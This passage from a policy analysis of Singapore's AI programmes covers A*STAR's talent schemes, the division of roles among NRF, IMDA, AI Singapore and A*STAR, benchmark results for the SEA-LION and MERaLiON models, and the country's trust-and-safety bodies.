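T-UP, which the 2019 Strategy recommended to small firms, seconds researchers to companies that couldn't easily hire people with the same skills. A*STAR (2018) reported that more than 760 of its researchers and engineers had helped over 600 companies to grow. These figures are only a rough guide to T-UP's scale, because they cover all technologies and may include other schemes. A company keeps the skills if the researcher teaches its staff or stays on. Otherwise, it may be left with a finished product that nobody there can improve.

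A*STAR also benefits from the AI Visiting Professorship, a national scheme that brings foreign researchers into long-term projects in Singapore. The Government of Singapore counted nine visiting professors in May 2026. Torsten Hoefler's hip fracture project, which began in 2025, shows why A*STAR is a useful partner for them. The project needs doctors, simulation experts and supercomputers, and A*STAR has simulation experts and hosts supercomputers. But A*STAR shares the project with others, so the scheme does not measure A*STAR's own recruitment.

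### The target of 15,000 practitioners

NAIS 2.0's best-known talent target is to triple the number of AI practitioners to 15,000 over five years, which means adding about 10,000. These practitioners have technical skills such as data science and machine learning, and most don't need a PhD. Even if A*STAR took in 79 scholars every year and all of them studied AI, it would add fewer than 400 people in five years.

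Most of the training comes from AISG and the TechSkills Accelerator (TeSA), a government scheme that helps people move into technology jobs. TeSA places trainees with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Singtel, and helps polytechnic, university and vocational students enter technical work. AISG runs the AI Apprenticeship Programme, which Smart Nation Singapore described in 2019 as nine months of full-time training on real company projects. It had produced 60 engineers by then. AISG now also places practitioners in the teams that build SEA-LION, its family of language models for Southeast Asia, so that they learn how to build and adapt such models.

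The 2026 Update reports "good momentum" towards the target but does not give the current number of practitioners, so readers cannot tell whether Singapore is on schedule.

A*STAR directly trains a small number of people from industry through the manufacturing centre. Gan (2026) said in *Speech by Minister of State for Trade and Industry Gan Siow Huang* that the centre had trained more than 160. Some of them may count towards the 15,000, but a factory engineer who has learned to manage one inspection model isn't necessarily an AI practitioner.

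A*STAR is better suited to the Update's newer emphasis on "AI bilingual" people, who know a field such as law, accountancy or biology well and can use AI in it. For the general workforce, the government plans to support 100,000 workers over three years, again largely through TeSA. In research, it wants scientists who can apply AI to their own subjects and AI experts who understand those subjects. A*STAR can offer this training through its ordinary work because it employs biologists, materials scientists and AI researchers. Tan made such "bilingual researchers" a priority for IAIC, but neither he nor the Update set a target for how many to train.

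## How the work is divided with AI Singapore, IMDA, the NRF and Smart Nation

A*STAR answers to the trade ministry, the NRF to the Prime Minister's Office, and IMDA and the Smart Nation offices to MDDI. AISG is based at NUS, according to the affiliations in *SEA-LION* (2025), by Ng, Nguyen and colleagues. The table gives each body's main jobs in AI, and a dash means no substantial role.

| Job | NRF | MDDI and Smart Nation | IMDA | AISG | A*STAR |
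|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the agenda | For public research | For AI nationally, under the National AI Council | For the digital and media sectors | Within its programme | Within its own institutes |
| Pay for AI research | Main funder | – | Supports some programmes | Passes on some public money | Mostly small internal grants |
| Do AI research | – | – | – | Builds models and datasets | Yes, in many fields |
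| Train people | Funds research talent | – | Technology workers, through TeSA | Engineers and apprentices | Researchers, through scholarships |
| Promote adoption | – | Sets national programmes | Smaller firms and the digital sector | Projects with companies | Manufacturers and users of its speech model |
| Write AI guidance | – | Policy and legislation | Main author of general guidance | – | – |

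AISG's role is the hardest to define because it does a little of almost everything. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* reports that the government committed over S$500 million to AI research through AISG, probably the same money counted in the 2019 Strategy. AISG funds its own engineers as well as projects elsewhere, including at A*STAR. On 1 July 2026, CNA reported that Christian Wolfrum, NTU's provost, would become AISG's executive chairman, the post that Ho Teck Hua held in 2019. MDDI and the NRF both spoke in support of the appointment, so AISG has ties to digital policy as well as research funding.

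The Smart Nation offices have moved the most, from the Prime Minister's Office to the communications ministry, which became MDDI in July 2024. Parliamentary replies reflect the move. In January 2024, Teo replied on the Prime Minister's behalf in *National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme*, as minister for communications and minister in charge of Smart Nation. Two years later, MDDI (2026) answered a similar question under its own name.

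This made digital policy more orderly, but research funding and A*STAR stayed outside the ministry. A project that needs the ministry, research funding and A*STAR still has to involve more than one ministry, as the government's language model programme did.

### The S$70 million language model programme

IMDA, AISG and A*STAR launched the National Multimodal LLM Programme on 4 December 2023, the same day as NAIS 2.0. A large language model (LLM) learns from text, most of it in a few widely spoken languages. The government wanted models that could handle Southeast Asian languages and local speech, including Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English.

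The NRF committed S$70 million to the programme over two years, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. IMDA led the programme, promoted the results and still handles enquiries from organisations that want to work with either model team. A*STAR's *SEA LLM* (2023) named the National Supercomputing Centre as the source of computing power.

Mah (2023) reported in *Singapore Budgets USD52M to Train LLM* that the partners planned to extend AISG's existing SEA-LION into a single model for both speech and text, with 30 to 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The programme instead produced two families of models.

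AISG builds SEA-LION by taking a large company's open model and training it further on regional text. This preserves most of the original model's abilities and is much cheaper than training one from scratch. For version 3, AISG trained Google's Gemma 2 on another 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then on about 1.5 million examples of instructions and answers, two-thirds of them in Southeast Asian languages. For version 4, training the Gemma edition alone used about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, according to *OpenSeal* (2026).

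The latest version of SEA-LION, 4.8, is built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports a score of 63.4 for the larger edition on SEA-HELM, AISG's own set of tests, compared with 49.3 for NVIDIA's original. But the model also uses Nemotron's system for dividing text into tokens, which produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as SEA-LION's earlier system did. As a result, the model can process less text in those languages at once and learns less from each example.

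A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research, since merged into IAIC, built the speech model, MERaLiON. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MERaLiON-AudioLLM*, describe three parts in the first version:

1. **An encoder** turns up to 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 lists of numbers. A*STAR started with OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognition model, and trained it further on local speech.
2. **An adaptor** combines every 15 lists into one, which leaves 100, and converts them into the form that a language model uses for words.
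3. **A text model** reads those 100 items together with the user's written instruction, and writes a reply. For this part A*STAR used SEA-LION version 3.

A*STAR trained the model on 260,000 hours of audio. A significant part came from IMDA's National Speech Corpus, about 10,600 hours of recordings of Singaporean English, which the team cleaned and adapted for several tasks. The main training run took two days on 128 NVIDIA H100 chips at the National Supercomputing Centre, which A*STAR hosts. The first MERaLiON combined NRF money, IMDA's recordings and AISG's text model with A*STAR's work on speech.

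The 17-member consortium mostly became involved after the first version of MERaLiON was built. The Government of Singapore credits the consortium with co-developing the model, but this seems to overstate its role in the first version, whose named authors all worked at A*STAR. IMDA says the members build on the model and develop uses for it, such as multilingual customer support. It names 12 early members, including DBS Bank, Grab, Microsoft and the National Supercomputing Centre. Members can share data and pool demand so that they don't each pay for the same integration work.

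### How well MERaLiON works

MERaLiON is strongest at transcribing local speech. The usual measure is the word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. On recordings full of Singaporean names, foods and places, He and colleagues measured a rate of 5% for the first version of MERaLiON, 19% for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and 33% for Whisper. MERaLiON had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test recordings.

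*SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested MERaLiON-2 more broadly, using over 97,000 samples across nine tasks and 11 languages. In transcription, MERaLiON-2 had the lowest average error rate of any open model, at 30%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 15% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 24%. Those averages include Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Filipino, which MERaLiON does not officially support. For the seven languages it does support, its average falls to about 16%, level with GPT-4o and closer to Gemini's 12%.

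Version 3 appears to be even better at the speech most important in Singapore. A*STAR's *MERaLiON-3-3B-ASR* reports an error rate of 12.5% for the agency's hosted service on Singaporean English, about half that of Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Hokkien, a Chinese dialect, the rate is 36%, the lowest of the systems A*STAR tested. But an error in about every third word is too many for most practical uses.

The evidence on understanding speech is more mixed. In tests by He and colleagues, a simple pipeline beat the first MERaLiON on all eight sets of spoken questions. In the pipeline, Whisper transcribed the audio and SEA-LION answered from the transcript. On public speeches in Singapore, for example, the pipeline scored 73 out of 100 and MERaLiON scored 60. The MERaLiON team later found version 3 practically level with Gemini 3 Flash on spoken questions, with MERaLiON scoring 59.6 and Gemini 59.8.

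The "E" in MERaLiON stands for "empathetic", but recognising emotion was a weakness in the first two versions. Liao and colleagues found that version 2 picked the right emotion only about a fifth of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better, but Kimi-Audio, a Chinese open model, scored around 40%. In the MERaLiON team's own tests, version 3 scored 57.0 on questions that combine what people say with how they say it, ahead of 54.5 for the next best model.

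Most of these results come from A*STAR staff, and some of the test recordings are not public, so outsiders can't fully check the results. AISG ran the closest thing to an outside test. In *SEA-HELM Audio*, Adila, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave SEA-LION 105 written instructions in Tamil, then had a synthetic voice read the same instructions for MERaLiON-3 to transcribe. Accuracy fell from 88% with typed instructions to 48% with spoken ones. A commercial pairing of ElevenLabs and Gemini 3.5 Flash also lost 40 points, so the problem is not unique to MERaLiON. The test is small and uses no real speakers, but it suggests that Tamil voice services are not yet reliable for instructions whose exact wording matters.

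There is less evidence on whether the models are useful in practice. The Government of Singapore counts over 60 deployments of SEA-LION, and says that organisations use MERaLiON in elderly care, financial services and protection against scam calls. GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, built its Sahabat-AI model on SEA-LION. PR Newswire reports over 90,000 downloads of the first MERaLiON, although downloads don't measure how much a model is used.

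In February 2026 He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked what outcome indicators and performance metrics the government used to judge the programme. MDDI named GoTo and the Monetary Authority of Singapore as users and said scientists and engineers had gained skills, but gave no figures. This is a poor answer for a S$70 million programme. The number of people using the deployed systems, or the time the systems save, would have been more informative.

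### Whether two model families duplicate effort

The overlap between A*STAR's work and AISG's has grown since 2023. *MERaLiON-TextLLM* (Huang, Vangani et al., 2025) describes A*STAR's own text model for Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Singlish. A*STAR no longer lists SEA-LION as a component of its speech model, and names Google's Gemma 2 as the base of MERaLiON-3. AISG, meanwhile, has started testing speech systems. The two teams have the same funder, and they now collect data in several of the same languages and adapt some of the same foreign models.

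The main argument for the split is that speech research needs recordings, accurate transcripts and knowledge of accents, while a text model needs large amounts of good writing. A*STAR already had speech researchers, and AISG already had SEA-LION. Separate models also let a company that handles only written documents go without a speech encoder, and let one with a voice service replace the text model when a better one appears. A second team also increases the number of engineers who know how to build models, which was one of the programme's goals.

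Duplicated computing costs little. Training MERaLiON-3 took about two and a half days on 128 chips, or roughly 7,700 chip-hours. At a few dollars per chip-hour, that comes to tens of thousands of dollars, not counting earlier experiments. Skilled staff and good data are much more expensive, so any waste is more likely to be in those areas.

On balance, the split makes sense as long as each team focuses on what it does best. The pipeline outperformed the first MERaLiON, which suggests that a good speech recogniser and a good regional text model can work well as separate parts. Adila and colleagues paired the two families in this way. A single model can still pick up tone and emotion that a transcript loses, so A*STAR has a reason to keep working on one, but it has less reason to build general text models that compete with SEA-LION.

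### Trust and safety

The division is clearer in trust and safety, where A*STAR hosts one of the four main bodies.

| Body | Host | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Foundation | IMDA | Testing tools for companies |
| Digital Trust Centre | NTU | Research on trust technologies, such as ways to share data privately |
| AI Safety Institute | NTU, through the Digital Trust Centre | Research on AI safety, and work with institutes abroad |
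| Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety | A*STAR | Research on preventing, detecting and limiting online harms |

IMDA comes closest to setting rules. It developed the government's voluntary governance frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, which dates from 2023 and has over 250 corporate members, helps companies check their AI systems. Its Project Moonshot is an open-source tool that combines standard tests with red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Independent firms had tested 30 applications in its Global AI Assurance Sandbox by May 2026. IMDA and the foundation use lessons from the sandbox to improve their testing guide.

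The online safety centre works on harms including AI-generated ones such as deepfakes. Its research could help a regulator decide what to require of social media companies, for example by showing how reliably software can spot a fake video. A*STAR contributes technical evidence and tools but has no power to make companies use them.

A*STAR also has safety responsibilities as a developer. It warns that MERaLiON-3 "has not been specifically aligned for safety" and leaves safeguards to its users. IMDA, by contrast, describes SEA-LION as safety-tuned for the region. A warning is reasonable for a research release, but MERaLiON is also a national model with uses in elderly care, where an unsafe reply could cause serious harm. An organisation that deploys it there needs to add safeguards and test them, and could start with IMDA's tools.

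### Where the lines blur

A*STAR researchers sometimes work on AISG projects, such as Joey Zhou's deepfake project. In such cases, AISG runs the programme and A*STAR supplies some of the people, so both can claim the results.

Responsibilities are also loosely divided in work for government agencies. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital tools for the whole public service. The Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) serves the police, immigration and other home affairs agencies. A*STAR is the research agency of the three, so it is the natural choice for problems that existing software can't solve.

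In practice, GovTech's contribution is easier to see than A*STAR's. The 2026 Update credits GovTech with a system that finds scam websites for the police and prevents millions of scam attempts each month. The Update names many other tools in public use, but credits none of those in its government chapter to A*STAR. MERaLiON is A*STAR's clearest route into this work, since HTX and the health ministry's Office for Healthcare Transformation both belong to its consortium. However, MERaLiON could duplicate an existing tool, because public officers already have Transcribe, which turns conversations into text, the task MERaLiON does best.

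The most sensitive overlap is between Tan Chorh Chuan's two posts. He is permanent secretary for national research and development, a senior post on the side of government that funds research, and he also chairs A*STAR, one of the main recipients of that funding.

There is a good case for the funder and the laboratories sharing a leader. A funder plans better if it knows what the laboratories can do, and few people in Singapore have the scientific and administrative experience for either job. A shared leader can also settle disputes between the two sides quickly, which is valuable when a programme depends on several agencies that answer to different ministers.

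The case for separation is that a funder has to be willing to cut a weak programme or move money to a university, and both are harder for someone who is also responsible for the agency that would lose out. Fair grant competitions only partly solve this, because a senior official can also influence which fields get a programme. Rival institutions may doubt the process even when nobody has done anything wrong, and some may stop applying.

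The government could keep most of the benefits of coordination by having Tan step aside from decisions that affect A*STAR's funding, if he doesn't already, and by publishing how it chooses projects and programmes.
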